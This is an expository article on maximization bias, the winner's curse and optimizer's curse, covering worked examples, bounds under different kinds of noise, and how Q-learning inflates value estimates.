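# Maximization bias: why picking the highest of several noisy estimates selects noise

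## Why is the highest of several noisy estimates too high?

Maximization bias occurs when someone scores several options, with some error in every score, and takes the highest score as the value of the best option. On average, that score is too high. This can occur even when the scorer is honest, the instrument works properly and each option's score is right on average. The effect appears in auctions, business decisions, randomized experiments and machine learning.

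Suppose two machines each make exactly 10 parts an hour. An inspector measures each machine once with a gauge that is equally likely to read one part too high or one part too low, independently for each machine. The gauge is unbiased because its readings for each machine average 10. The four equally likely pairs of readings are 9 and 9, 9 and 11, 11 and 9, and 11 and 11. The higher reading is 9 in the first pair and 11 in the other three, so it averages 10.5. An inspector who reports the higher reading as the better machine's output is therefore half a part too high on average, even though neither machine is better. With three such machines, seven of the eight equally likely combinations include at least one reading of 11, so the highest reading averages 10.75.

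Every reading is the sum of a true value, which is the average result the option would give over unlimited trials, and noise, which is the difference between the reading and that average. The noise cancels out over all the readings the inspector takes. But the inspector keeps only the higher of two readings, and so keeps a low one only when both are low. The choice of option therefore depends on noise as well as true value, and when the true values are identical, it depends on noise alone.

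The same thing happens to researchers who try a learning algorithm with many settings and report the best result. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, Van Hasselt (2013) recounts a test by Varma and Simon of one kind of classifier on an artificial problem where its actual error rate was 50%. The lowest estimated error rate across the settings was 41.7%.

### The inequality

Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true values of n options and X₁, …, Xₙ the estimates, each unbiased, so that the expected value E[Xᵢ] equals μᵢ. Then

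E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]).

The right-hand side is the highest true value. For the two machines, counting only the errors of +1 or −1, the left-hand side is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5 and the right-hand side is 0.

Let b be the option that is truly best, which doesn't depend on the measurements. The highest estimate can never be lower than b's estimate, X_b, because X_b is one of the candidates. So the average of the highest estimate is at least the average of X_b, which is b's true value, μ_b. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the same result in *Valuing Winners* from Jensen's inequality, which applies because the maximum is a convex function.

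Van Hasselt proves that the two sides are equal only if the best option is certain to receive the highest estimate. Any chance that a worse option will outscore it creates some bias, and so does any chance that options tied for best will receive different estimates.

The bias arises only when the errors differ between options. The machine example adapts one from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), and Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints their variant in which the two errors always agree. Both readings are then 11 half the time and 9 half the time, so the higher of the two averages 10 and there is no bias. In real cases, the errors tend to be partly shared. Smith and Winkler give the example of rival plans for developing one oil field. If every plan relies on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground, a mistake in that guess raises or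 lowers the estimates for all the plans together and favours none of them. The bias then comes only from the errors specific to each plan.

### Bias, overstatement and loss

The highest estimate can be too high compared with the true value of the best option available, or with the true value of the chosen option, c, which is the one with the highest estimate. The size of the overestimate depends on which comparison is used.

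- *Maximization bias* is the expected highest estimate minus the highest true value: E[X_c] − μ_b.
- *Overstatement* is the chosen option's estimate minus that same option's true value: X_c − μ_c. Its positive average is the winner's curse.
- *Selection loss* is the highest true value minus the true value of the option chosen: μ_b − μ_c.

One line of algebra connects them:

X_c − μ_c = (X_c − μ_b) + (μ_b − μ_c).

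The two μ_b terms cancel, and averaging both sides shows that overstatement equals maximization bias plus selection loss. Berman and colleagues derive the same identity in their work on commercial experiments that compare several versions of a treatment. They call the gap to the best option the "global" winner's curse, the gap to the chosen option the "selective" winner's curse, and the selection loss "regret."

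For an example of all three, suppose machine B makes 11 parts an hour, machine A still makes 10, and the gauge is unchanged.

| Reading of A | Reading of B | Machine chosen | Highest reading minus 11 | Overstatement | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | B | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 11 | 10 | A | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 11 | 12 | B | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | | | +0.25 | +0.5 | 0.25 |

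On average, the inspector forecasts 11.25 parts an hour and gets 10.75. Picking a machine at random would have given 10.5. Measuring therefore adds 0.25 parts an hour, but the forecast implies a gain of 0.75.

With the two identical machines, the average overstatement is again 0.5, but now all of it is maximization bias. The selection loss is zero because no choice between identical machines can be wrong. A disappointed chooser therefore cannot conclude that another option would have been better. Correcting the forecast is also different from improving the choice. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, picking the treatment with the highest raw average limited regret best, while other methods gave less biased estimates for the winner when the treatments were alike.

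Even specialists have missed this distinction. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated a choice among three options with true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ and noise with a standard deviation of 1. They reported an "expected disappointment", or average overstatement, of 0.22 at Δ = 1. After a reader pointed out an error in the simulation, they corrected the figure to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler 2007). Calculating the expected maximum directly shows that the original 0.22 is the maximization bias, and the missing 0.32 is the selection loss. At Δ = 2 the correction raised the figure from 0.05 to 0.21. The difference of 0.16 is again the selection loss, because the simulated chooser was wrong 8% of the time and a wrong choice nearly always lost 2 in true value. With three equal options, both versions give 0.85 because the selection loss is zero.

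A reported gain can also be entirely overstatement. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a real policy problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment policy could beat a random one. They then applied a published method that fits a statistical model to past data, uses the model to find a good policy, and uses model predictions again to estimate how good that policy is. The method reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem range from 22% to 75%.

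This does not show that the published gains are false. One of the teams that reported them has begun to re-estimate its gains with a method that does not rely on predicted outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues describe the preliminary results as promising. Their simulation also includes systematic model error, whereas the machine example has only random noise. A second model of the same kind may repeat a systematic error even when it is fitted to fresh data. Still, evaluating decisions with model predictions is common. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model predictions for the evaluation, and 35 of the 53 used the same model to optimize the decision and to evaluate it.

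### From oil leases to decision analysis

The effect's best-known name, the winner's curse, comes from the oil industry. In sealed-bid sales of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, each company estimated what a tract was worth, and the highest bid won. AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* recounts how Atlantic Refining bought nearly everything it bid on at one sale and was then short of money for a couple of years. Before a later sale, everyone at the company tried to compensate at the same time. The geologists lowered the odds of success, the geophysicists shrank the targets, and the research department had already taken off about 30%. Atlantic's bids were so low that it bought nothing.

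Three of its researchers, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, worked out a more orderly discount. In 1971 they published "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", the paper in which the term "winner's curse" first appeared. They claimed, as quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*, that "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize". They added that this would happen even if the companies' estimates were correct on average for every tract. *On Competitive Bidding* develops a formal model of such sales that supports the claim.

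The inspector is one person estimating several things, whereas in an auction of this kind several bidders each have a private estimate of a single thing, which is worth the same to all of them. Economists call this a common-value auction. The arithmetic is the same as in the equal-options case. The tract holds the same oil whoever wins it, so there is no selection loss, and any amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the common value is overstatement. This overstatement harms the winner through the price it pays. Thaler (1988) distinguishes two forms of the harm in *The Winner's Curse*. The winner may pay more than the tract is worth, or may merely earn less than the company's experts had led it to expect.

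Discounting also works differently in an auction. An inspector who subtracts the same amount from every reading still picks the same machine and only makes a more cautious forecast. A bidder who subtracts something changes its chance of winning. It has to ask what the tract is worth given that every rival thought less of it, and the answer depends on how many rivals there are and how they bid. The highest estimate is too high however they bid, but the highest bid need not be, because, as Thaler points out, fully rational bidders would allow for this and escape the curse altogether.

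In experiments, people mostly fail to allow for this bias. Thaler describes 48 auctions from *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983), in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects worth $8 each. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have protected them from overpaying, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost $2.01 on average.

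Evidence from the oil leases themselves is more mixed. One analysis that Thaler cites covered 1,223 Gulf leases issued between 1954 and 1969. It found that 62% of the leases were dry and that the average loss per lease was $192,128 in present value. Another team studied the same sales using a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and concluded that the companies had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders in that second study would have earned more by bidding less. Low profits alone are weak evidence for the curse because they depend so much on the accounting. The finding about lower bids is more direct evidence because it concerns the bidding itself.

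Decision analysts found the same effect in choices that involve no rivals. When an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate, the client is disappointed more often than chance would suggest. Harrison and March wrote about this "postdecision surprise" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, mentions "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a paper the blogger co-wrote that came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and overlapped heavily with it.

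Van Hasselt notes that researchers have rediscovered the bias several times, in fields including economics, decision making and the evaluation of algorithms. His own earlier work was on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Like the inspector, such a program chooses among many noisy estimates, but some of its learning rules, including Q-learning, repeatedly take the highest estimate and build further estimates on it. A system that draws several answers from a language model and returns the one with the top score makes the inspector's choice only once per question.

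## How large is the bias, and why is it largest when options are nearly equal?

The inspector's bias of half a part for two identical machines holds only for a gauge that always errs by exactly one part. In general, the bias depends on the number of options, how noisy the estimates are and how far apart the true values are.

### Options with the same true value

When every option has the same true value, the highest estimate exceeds that value by the largest of the n errors. The bias is therefore the average size of the largest error. The usual model of noise is the normal distribution, the bell curve in which about two-thirds of errors lie within one standard deviation, σ, of zero and about 95% within two. If the errors are independent,

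E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] − μ = σκₙ,

where μ is the common true value and κₙ is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Number of options, n | κₙ | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

*A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (Michelen, 2019) lists exact values of κₙ for up to five draws, beginning with κ₂ = 1/√π. There appears to be no closed formula for general n, so values for more than five draws come from numerical calculation.

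The last column is a common shortcut. Its ratio to κₙ approaches 1 as n grows, but very slowly. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, study systems that revise their own prompts and keep the revisions that score better. They point out that the shortcut gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the right figure is 1.03. Even at 100 options it is 21% too high. A closer approximation appears in *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper about random walks:

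κₙ ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln n),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For 100 options this gives 2.56, which is about 2% too high. The shortcut does work as a ceiling. For equal options with normal noise, the bias never exceeds σ√(2 ln n), even if the errors are correlated.

The bias grows in proportion to the noise, σ, but much more slowly with the number of options, n. With ten equal options, the bias is 1.54σ. Doubling the noise would double that bias, as would increasing the number of options from ten to between 500 and 600.

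With a fixed testing budget, adding options also makes each estimate noisier, because each option gets fewer measurements. Van Hasselt simulated 100,000 website visitors shared equally among a number of ads, all with a true click rate of 50%. With ten ads, each gets 10,000 visitors, the standard deviation of each estimated click rate is 0.5 percentage points, and σκₙ is 0.8 points. With 1,000 ads, each gets only 100 visitors, the standard deviation rises to 5 points, and σκₙ is 16 points, which would put the highest estimate at about 66%. In the simulation with 1,000 ads, the highest estimate was more than 15 points too high on average, in line with this calculation.

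Normal errors have no maximum size. Suppose instead that every error between −ε and ε is equally likely. To find the bias, rescale each error to a number U between 0 and 1, so that the error equals ε(2U − 1). All n of these numbers lie below u with probability uⁿ, so the largest exceeds u with probability 1 − uⁿ. The average of the largest is the area under that probability as u runs from 0 to 1:

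∫₀¹ (1 − uⁿ) du = n/(n + 1).

Converting back to the original scale gives a bias of

ε(2n/(n + 1) − 1) = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

The bias is ε/3 for two options and 0.82ε for ten, and it never reaches ε. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver prove this formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016) and credit Thrun and Schwartz (1993) with first using it to study overestimation in Q-learning.

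This uniform noise has a standard deviation of σ = ε/√3. For two options, the bias is 0.58σ, compared with 0.56σ for normal noise with the same standard deviation. For 100 options, it is 1.70σ with uniform noise and 2.51σ with normal noise. The shape of the distribution hardly matters with a few options, but with many, the bias depends on how often very large errors occur.

### Two options with a gap between them

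Now suppose one of two options is better by a gap, δ. The highest estimate equals the better option's estimate plus any amount by which the worse option's estimate exceeds it. Since the better option's estimate is right on average, the bias equals the average of this excess, counting zero when there is none.

Let θ be the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. When the errors are independent and both have standard deviation σ, θ = √2 σ, or about 1.41σ. With normal noise:

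- maximization bias = θφ(δ/θ) − δΦ(−δ/θ)
- selection loss = δΦ(−δ/θ)
- average overstatement = θφ(δ/θ)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, which is e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), or 0.399 at x = 0. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from that curve falls below x. The worse option gets the higher estimate with probability Φ(−δ/θ), and the selection loss is this probability times δ, the value lost by choosing the worse option. The overstatement is the bias plus the loss, so the two δΦ(−δ/θ) terms cancel.

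The bias formula follows from Clark's identity for the maximum of two normal variables. *Propagating Elevation-Map Uncertainty Through the Contact Maximum in Closed Form* (Kučera and Zimmermann, 2026) applies the identity to a rover driving over rough ground. A rigid wheel rests on the highest point beneath it, and the rover's map has only an uncertain height for each patch of ground. The calculation is the same, but the excess is a real height that the planner has to add rather than an error.

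For σ = 1 and independent noise, the formulas give:

| Gap, δ | Chance of choosing the worse option | Maximization bias | Selection loss | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The bias is largest when the options are equal, for any number of options and any kind of noise. When all the true values are the same, the option with the largest error is always chosen. When they differ, that option's true value is sometimes too low for it to be chosen, and the option chosen instead has a smaller error. The average overstatement is therefore largest when the options are equal. The bias is this overstatement minus the selection loss, which is never negative and is zero for equal options, so the bias is also largest when they are equal.

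In the two-option formula, the bias falls at a rate of Φ(−δ/θ) as the gap widens, which is the chance that the worse option has the higher estimate. This chance is one half when the options are equal and approaches zero as the gap grows, so the bias falls quickly at first and then levels off near zero.

Unlike the bias, selection loss is largest at a moderate gap. It is zero when the options are equal, because neither choice is worse, and close to zero when the gap is very large, because wrong choices almost never happen. It peaks at 0.17θ, when the gap is about 0.75θ. For independent noise, this is a loss of 0.24σ at a gap of about 1.06σ, so the row for δ = 1 is close to the worst case. Someone choosing between near-equal options will get a badly inflated score but will lose little by choosing wrongly. At a gap of about one σ, the score is less inflated, but wrong choices are common enough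 to matter.

### The gap counts only in proportion to the noise

Two options whose values differ by 3 are easy to tell apart when σ = 1. When σ = 10, the same options are nearly equal relative to the noise. The worse one has the higher estimate 42% of the time, and the bias is 4.3, which is larger than the gap between the options. Kučera and Zimmermann use this point to criticize the softmax, a common way of smoothing a maximum, because it weights options by their estimated values alone. If the noise grows while the estimated values stay the same, each of two options comes closer to an even chance of being highest, but the softmax weights don't change.

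In the rover data, nearly all of the excess height came from the closer comparisons. On two test drives, one patch of ground led the other by at least 2θ in 68% and 73% of 216,000 pairwise comparisons. When Kučera and Zimmermann left those comparisons out, the total excess height fell by only 0.63% and 0.55%.

Adding options can also turn a well-separated set into a near-equal one. In a second simulation, van Hasselt spread the ads' true click rates evenly between 2% and 5% and divided 300,000 visitors equally among them. With 30 ads, each gets 10,000 visitors, and the standard deviation of the best ad's estimate is about 0.2 percentage points, so ads at opposite ends of the range are about 14 standard deviations apart. With 3,000 ads, each gets 100 visitors, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points, and the range of true click rates is 1.4 standard deviations wide. He compared the highest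 estimate with cross-validation methods, which estimate the chosen ad's click rate from separate data. The highest estimate was the most accurate method with 30 ads and the least accurate with 3,000.

Taking more measurements reduces the bias, and the proportional reduction is larger when the options' true values differ. Averaging four readings of each option halves σ. If a single reading has σ = 1, this halves the bias for two equal options, from 0.56 to 0.28. With a gap of 1 between the true values, the bias falls from 0.20 to 0.03, because the gap is now twice as large relative to the noise.

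The chooser can't correct the bias directly with these formulas, because they require the true gap, which the chooser doesn't know. Substituting the observed gap doesn't solve this, because the observed gap is too large on average. When the noise is normal, no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased in every case.

### Shared noise

In the two-option formulas, noise enters only through θ, and any error that the options share, like the common oil estimate behind the rival drilling plans, drops out of it. In general,

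θ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2cσ₁σ₂,

where c is the correlation between the two errors: 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. With equal noise this becomes θ² = 2σ²(1 − c). A correlation of 0.9 reduces θ from 1.41σ to 0.45σ, and the bias for two equal options from 0.56σ to 0.18σ.

The same reduction applies to any number of equal options. If every pair of errors has correlation c, each error consists of a part common to all the options, with variance cσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − c)σ². The common part averages zero, so the bias comes from the individual parts alone and is

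σκₙ√(1 − c).

Sixteen equal options with a correlation of 0.9 therefore have a bias of 0.56σ, the same as two equal options with independent errors.

Hu and Tang's systems score several new versions of a prompt against the current version on the same questions. If the current version was lucky on those questions, every measured gain is too low by the same amount. In the experiments, the candidates' individual errors made up 44% to 60% of the error variance, so the correlation between measured gains was between 0.40 and 0.56. For equally good candidates, the bias would then be 66% to 77% of σκₙ, its value for independent errors.

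Shared error can still make a single forecast badly wrong, even though it averages out over many such decisions.

Negative correlation between the errors makes the bias larger. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads and the number of tails each average 50, but every extra head means one fewer tail, so c = −1. Each count has a standard deviation of 5, which makes θ = 10, and the larger count averages about 54. With independent errors of the same size, it would average less than 53. Michelen solves a general version of this problem, in which balls fall at random into several equally likely bins. A ball that lands in one bin can't land in another, so the errors are again negatively correlated. With many bins, the correlation is slight and barely affects the bias.

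### Unequal noise

If the inspector measures some options less well than others, the highest estimate tends to belong to a badly measured one. Suppose ten machines have the same true output. The inspector averages nine readings for each of the first nine machines but reads the tenth only once. Averaging nine readings divides the noise by three, so the tenth estimate is three times as noisy as the others. It is the highest about 31% of the time, instead of 10%. It is also the lowest about 31% of the time, but an inspector looking for the best machine ignores low estimates.

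If there are only two options, with equal true values and normally distributed errors, each has the higher estimate half the time, even if one is noisier. But the noisier option's errors are larger on average when it is picked. If the errors are independent, each option's share of the average overstatement equals its share of the total variance. An option with three times the standard deviation of the other therefore accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the overstatement.

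In large groups, a modest difference in noise matters more than a very large difference in the number of options. *Asymptotic Probabilities of Attaining the Maximum in Heterogeneous Gaussian Samples* (2026) compares n options with noise σ > 1 to a second group with noise 1. For the second group to have a comparable chance of supplying the highest estimate, its size N has to grow roughly as n^(σ²), apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent follows from the shortcut for κₙ, since σ√(2 ln n) equals √(2 ln N) when N = n^(σ²).

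Like the shortcut, this rule is accurate only for large groups. It implies that 10,000 options are needed to match the expected maximum of ten options with twice the noise, but between 500 and 600 are enough. Even so, the highest estimate among ten poorly tested options can be expected to match the highest among several hundred well-tested ones that are just as good.

### Limits for any kind of noise

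The figures so far rest on particular shapes of noise, mostly the normal distribution. Other results need only the size of the errors. One upper limit, which van Hasselt takes from work by Aven in 1985, uses only the variances of the estimates:

bias ≤ √( ((n − 1)/n) × (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ).

When all the options have the same noise, this simplifies to σ√(n − 1). For ten options the limit is 3σ, about twice the bias under independent normal noise.

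Identically distributed errors can reach this limit, but van Hasselt's statement that independent ones do so is too strong. The errors that reach it, described by Papadatos (2014) in *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information*, are heavily dependent. For example, suppose there are ten equal options and σ = 1, and each time one option, chosen at random, has an error of +3 while each of the others has an error of −1/3. Over many repetitions, each option's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest estimate is always exactly 3 too high.

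When errors are independent, the number of lucky options varies from one set of estimates to the next, so it can't be exactly one every time. Papadatos quotes an older limit on the expected difference between the highest and lowest of several independent, identically distributed values. For ten equal options with symmetric errors, that limit implies a bias of at most 1.62σ, which is close to the 1.54σ for normally distributed errors.

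A further limit, by Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo, takes account of gaps between the true values. For two options with equal noise, it works out at

bias ≤ √(σ² + δ²/4) − δ/2.

With σ = 1, the limit on the bias is 1 for equal options, 0.62 at a gap of 1 and 0.30 at a gap of 3. Independent normal noise produces a bias of only 0.01 at a gap of 3. A wide gap is therefore much less certain to keep the bias small when the shape of the noise is unknown. If very large errors are rare but possible, a much worse option can occasionally have the highest estimate by a wide margin, which raises the average overestimate.

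There is also a lower limit, from van Hasselt and colleagues. They consider m options with the same true value and a single set of estimates whose errors add up to zero but are not all zero. Let C be the mean squared error, that is, the average over the m options of the squared difference between estimate and true value. Then the highest estimate is too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1)).

The result applies to each such set of estimates, not just to an average over many sets, so the errors need not be independent or even random. The condition that the errors add up to zero rules out a shift that moves all the estimates up or down together. With such a shift, the same limit applies to how far the highest estimate exceeds the average estimate, with C measured around that average.

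To prove this by contradiction, call the limit L and suppose that every error is below L. The errors add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is negative. The number of errors that are zero or positive, k, is therefore at most m − 1. These k errors add up to less than kL, and their squares add up to less than kL². The negative errors balance them, so the absolute values of the negative errors also add up to less than kL, and their squares add up to less than k²L². All the squares together add up to less than k(k + 1)L². Since k is at most m − 1, this bound is at most (m − 1)mL², which equals mC. But the squares add up to exactly mC by the definition of C, so at least one error must be L or more.

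For two options the errors must be +√C and −√C, so the lower limit is exact. With more options this limit falls, although the typical bias rises. The limit describes the most favourable arrangement of errors, in which one option is badly underrated and all the others are slightly overrated. With ten options and C = 1, that arrangement is one error of −3 and nine of +1/3, the reverse of the pattern that reaches Aven's upper limit. With 101 options, it is one error of −10 and a hundred of +0.1. Adding options divides the overrating among more of them, so the smallest possible excess shrinks.

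Ordinary noise rarely produces such an arrangement. When van Hasselt and colleagues simulated equal options with independent normal errors, the bias rose with the number of options, as κₙ does. As the number of options increases from 10 to 100, the lower limit falls from 0.33√C to 0.10√C, while the expected bias under independent normal noise rises from 1.54σ to 2.51σ.

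## How does Q-learning turn a small bias into a large one?

Q-learning, a learning rule that Watkins introduced in 1989, takes the highest of several noisy estimates after every action and uses it to adjust another estimate. A later update may pick that adjusted estimate as the highest, so the bias from the earlier update passes into the later one.

### The maximum inside the update

At each step, a reinforcement learner is in some situation, called a state. It chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half.

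Q-learning keeps a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This is its estimate of the total discounted reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, and the learning rate, α, sets how far the old Q-value moves towards it.

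The learner has seen only the first reward, r, so it uses its own estimate of the next state's value for the rest of the target. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. The next state's true value is the highest true value among its actions, but Q-learning uses the highest Q-value instead. Q-learning is a single estimator, meaning that it uses the same Q-values to pick the best action and to estimate that action's value. Every target therefore includes the maximization bias of the next state's Q-values, multiplied by γ.

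### How the bias accumulates

In the simplest case, every action leads back to the same state and all the actions have the same true value. Suppose the Q-values are right on average at first, but noisy, so that the highest is too high by b. The targets are then too high by γb on average. Once the Q-values have moved to those targets, they are all too high by γb, and the highest is too high by γb + b. At γ = 0.95, the average excess is 0.95b after one such round, 1.85b after two and 7.6b after ten. If b stays the same, the excess in the Q-values, B, stops growing when it equals the excess in the targets:

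B = γ(B + b), so B = γb/(1 − γ).

B is 9b at γ = 0.9, 19b at γ = 0.95, and 99b at γ = 0.99. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), a paper on correcting the bias, describes this process as a positive feedback loop. The inflation levels off because each round passes on only the fraction γ of what already exists.

Errors that average zero build up much less than a constant bias does. According to *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026), errors with the same sign add up in proportion to the length of a chain of steps, while weakly correlated errors that average zero partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the length. Discounting limits both kinds of growth once the chain is longer than about 1/(1 − γ) steps. If independent errors with a standard deviation of b replaced the constant bias in the example, their combined standard deviation at γ = 0.95 would be 3.0b, compared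 with the inflation of 19b from the constant bias.

The formula illustrates the mechanism, but it doesn't predict how large the inflation will be in a real learner, because b is constant only if the noise is constant. When Q-learning stores its Q-values in a table, tries every action repeatedly and lowers its learning rate suitably, the noise averages out and the Q-values eventually reach the true values. But inflation that has already spread can take a very long time to disappear.

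### Roulette

Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), tested Q-learning on roulette. The learner can place one of 170 different $1 bets or walk away. Nearly every bet loses $0.053 on average, and the worst loses $0.079. Walking away ends the game and is worth $0. Every bet leads back to the same state, where the best action is to walk away, so a bet's true value is its average loss. The discount factor was 0.95, and each trial updated all 171 actions.

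After 100,000 trials with a linear learning rate, which is 1/n for an action's nth update, Q-learning valued every bet between $22.63 and $22.67. With a polynomial rate of 1/n^0.8, which gives recent targets more weight, it valued every bet between $9.58 and $9.64. In either case, a learner that took the action with the highest Q-value would never leave the table.

Two trials are enough to give a losing bet a high value. Suppose a bet on a single number wins on the first trial, gaining $35. The linear learning rate is 1 for the first update, so this bet's Q-value becomes $35, and on the second trial the target for every bet includes 0.95 × $35 = $33.25. A bet that loses both times has targets of −$1 and $32.25. Its Q-value is their average, $15.63.

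Roulette is a severe case because the bets are nearly equal in value. The payout of a single-number bet has a standard deviation of $5.76, more than 100 times the difference in true value between betting and walking away. The differences among the bets are even smaller. For a long time, which bet has the highest Q-value is a matter of luck, and any of the 170 bets could be the lucky one. Since every bet leads back to the same state, a lucky overestimate for one raises the targets for all the others.

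By the end of the experiment, new noise can account for only a small part of the inflation. After 100,000 spins, the average payout of a single-number bet has a standard deviation of about 2 cents. The highest of 170 such averages would be about 5 cents too high, which becomes roughly $1 under the accumulation formula. The other $21 or so seen with the linear rate must be left over from earlier trials.

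The inflation lasts so long because the linear rate makes each Q-value the plain average of all its past targets, so the inflated early targets never lose weight relative to later ones. Even without new noise, the inflation after n trials would shrink only in proportion to n^−(1 − γ), which is n^−0.05 here. Halving it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many trials. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 trials would remove 11% of it, compared with about 60% under the polynomial rate.

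A general guarantee for Q-learning includes the same factor of a million. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) compares published limits on how many samples Q-learning needs to bring every Q-value within a chosen distance of its true value. The limit for the linear rate includes the factor 2^(1/(1 − γ)), which is 2²⁰, or about a million, at γ = 0.95.

Better learning rates remove this factor, but taking the maximum still increases the number of samples Q-learning needs. Li and colleagues prove that this number grows as 1/(1 − γ)³ when each state has only one action, and so nothing to maximize over, but as 1/(1 − γ)⁴ when there are two or more. Some other methods need a number that grows only as 1/(1 − γ)³ even with multiple actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the difference is a factor of 20 at γ = 0.95. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*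 (2026) interprets this result as a measure of how many more samples are needed because of overestimation. The proof uses a specially constructed problem with four states and two actions, so this is a worst-case measure, and many problems may be easier.

### Two small problems with wrong choices

In Van Hasselt's second test, the learner starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the opposite corner. Each step before the goal brings a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, for an average of −1. At the goal, any action brings a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The best route takes four moves and one final action, for an average reward of 0.2 per step. At the start, moving towards the goal has a true value of about 0.36, which is only about 1 more than walking into a wall, while a single reward before the goal has a standard deviation of 11.

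Q-learning performed poorly on this task. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) repeated the experiment in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* and found that Q-learning's highest Q-value in the starting state averaged about 14.75, although no state in the grid is worth more than 5.

They also reduced the inflation without changing the maximum. A constant learning rate of 0.05, which makes old targets fade, cut the overestimate at the start from 14.4 to 0.1. Lowering γ to 0.6 cut it to 1.25. This fits the accumulation formula, in which the multiplier γ/(1 − γ) falls from 19 to 1.5. Replacing each reward with a running average, which removes some of the noise before it reaches the maximum, left the estimate 1.42 too low. All three changes increased the rewards the learner earned. But the researchers chose the best setting for each change by experiment and call their results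 preliminary. Lowering γ also changes the problem, and a learner that gives too little weight to later rewards may not learn the best route.

In a standard textbook example, a learner makes the wrong choice after the bias has passed back only one step. The learner starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0, but leads to state B, which offers many actions. Each action ends the episode with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore worth −0.1, so going right is better on average.

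However, about 46% of the rewards in B are positive. All Q-values start at zero, so a single positive reward is enough to make the highest Q-value in B positive. The update for going left from A moves that action's Q-value toward this highest value, while going right still has a Q-value of 0. As a result, Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right. It largely corrects this with experience, but the noise never fully disappears because the example uses a constant learning rate of 0.1. Even in the long run, the learner goes left about 5% more often than it should.

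### The first analysis

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) were the first to analyse the effect, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, after unexplained failures in work on robots and chess. They studied the noise that comes from function approximation. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the learner uses a function approximator, such as a neural network, to estimate Q-values in one state from experience in others. These estimates contain errors even when the rewards aren't random.

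Thrun and Schwartz assumed uniform errors between −ε and ε. For n equally good actions, the highest Q-value is then too high by c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, as derived earlier, and the target is too high by γc. They expected the bias to come close to this maximum in navigation, where many movements lead to roughly equally good places, and to be smaller in games, because there are usually only a few good moves.

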